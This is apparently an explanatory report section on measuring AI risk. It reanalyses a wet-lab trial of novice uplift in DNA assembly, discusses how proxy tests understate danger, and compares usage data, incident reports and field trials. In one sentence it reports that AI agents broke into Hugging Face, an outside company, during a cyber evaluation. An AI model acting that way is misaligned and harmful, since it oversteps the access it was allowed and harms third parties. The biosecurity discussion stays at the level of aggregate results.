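Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. The aim was to learn whether participants had failed because they lacked practical skill or because the AI had given them bad advice.

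Participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

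The success rate for the practical work was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had received good advice and had done the practical work equally well, about 25 would have succeeded, twice the actual number. This estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even in this group, 17 of 29 failed, so practical skill is still a serious obstacle.

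Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts. Newer models would therefore probably help novices more, though only another trial could show how much. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These are closer to laboratory work than many earlier tests, but they measure how well an agent interprets results, not whether a novice can produce them.

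Time is a bigger obstacle to running trials than money. METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and the results came out six months after the laboratory work ended. Developers will have replaced the models tested in a trial on this schedule by the time its results come out.

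Even a perfect trial would leave other steps toward a real attack unmeasured. This one provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that what the results mean for biosecurity depends on factors outside the trial. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate those factors. Before the results were known, such a group had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both forecasts were too high, which is a reason for caution about estimates of steps that nobody has measured.

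### How proxies can understate risk

In both the coding and biology studies, test scores made models look more useful than they were in practice. Proxy measures can also make a model look less dangerous than it is.

An effect too small for a trial to detect can matter a great deal when many people are exposed to it. The laboratory trial couldn't reliably distinguish a success rate of 6.6% from one of 12%, but if 10,000 people attempted the same work, that difference would mean about 540 additional successes.

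People can also try again. METR gave the coding agents one attempt, and the novices had unlimited attempts but only eight weeks. Someone with a year could recover from more mistakes. Trying again helps little if a model keeps recommending the wrong DNA fragments, but a person who gets stuck with one model can return to the problem when a better one comes out. A test of a single model doesn't include these later attempts.

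Tools can be more powerful together than separately. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to carry out. After more than 36,000 experiments, making a protein cost $422 per gram, down from the previous record of $698. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data analysis tools at the same time.

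The team improved the biological materials at the same stage, so the project didn't test the tools on their own. People also chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. But the project shows how a robotic laboratory can take over the practical work that held back the novices. A trial in which people do everything by hand would underestimate what someone could do with access to such a laboratory, unless the laboratory's operators screened requests.

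A proxy also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to measure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, their score on the assigned tasks would not have revealed the danger to an outside company. The five-link calculation likewise omits any hazard that nobody has listed, however likely it is.

### Three ways to measure exposure

Researchers can estimate exposure from usage data, incident reports or field trials. Each gives direct evidence about the real world, but from a biased sample.

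Usage data show how many people use a system and what they do with it, but different methods can give very different answers. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of commits to public GitHub projects by early 2026. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Neither figure measures how much code AI writes overall. The first covers one tool worldwide and misses code that developers submit under their own names. The second covers all tools, but only for Python code in the United States, and it depends on the classifier's accuracy.

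Public data also omit many users. Using GitHub's internal records, Demirer and colleagues found that their public data identified 24.2% of the people who used independent coding agents. The data captured 72.9% of the identified users' activity with the agents, so the data describe these users well but provide little information about the other three-quarters.

A developer's records may miss the users who matter most for measuring deliberate misuse. The developer can search those records for suspicious requests, but a careful attacker may spread requests over several accounts or run an openly available model on a private computer. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that attackers have moved elsewhere.

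Incident reports describe actual harm or near misses, and they can reveal hazards that no test included. But an incident enters the record only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. Suppose a database receives 10 reports one year and 40 the next. If use grew eightfold and the share of incidents reported fell from 20% to 10%, the number of incidents rose from 50 to 400 and the rate per use didn't change. The fourfold rise in reports matches neither the change in the number of incidents nor the change in the rate.

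Comparing two separate databases can help estimate how many incidents are missing. If one contains 40 incidents, the other 30, and 12 appear in both, the second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 30 / 0.3 = 100 in total. This method assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. In practice, both will probably include the most newsworthy cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

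Field trials are the best of the three for establishing cause, because they assign access to the AI at random. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. Benchmark scores and usage figures could not have shown this, since developers may use a tool often even when it slows them down.

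However, randomisation doesn't make the participants or tasks typical. In an update on its developer research, METR (2026) describes selection problems. If developers withhold the tasks for which they most want AI, a trial will underestimate how much AI helps them. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and also plans to use observational data and questionnaires.

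Participants in misuse trials are even less typical. Four-fifths of those in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Someone planning an attack may be more determined and have more time, or may be less competent and have no laboratory. Researchers can't recruit such people or let participants cause real harm, so even the best trial can measure only how AI affects the steps leading up to such harm.
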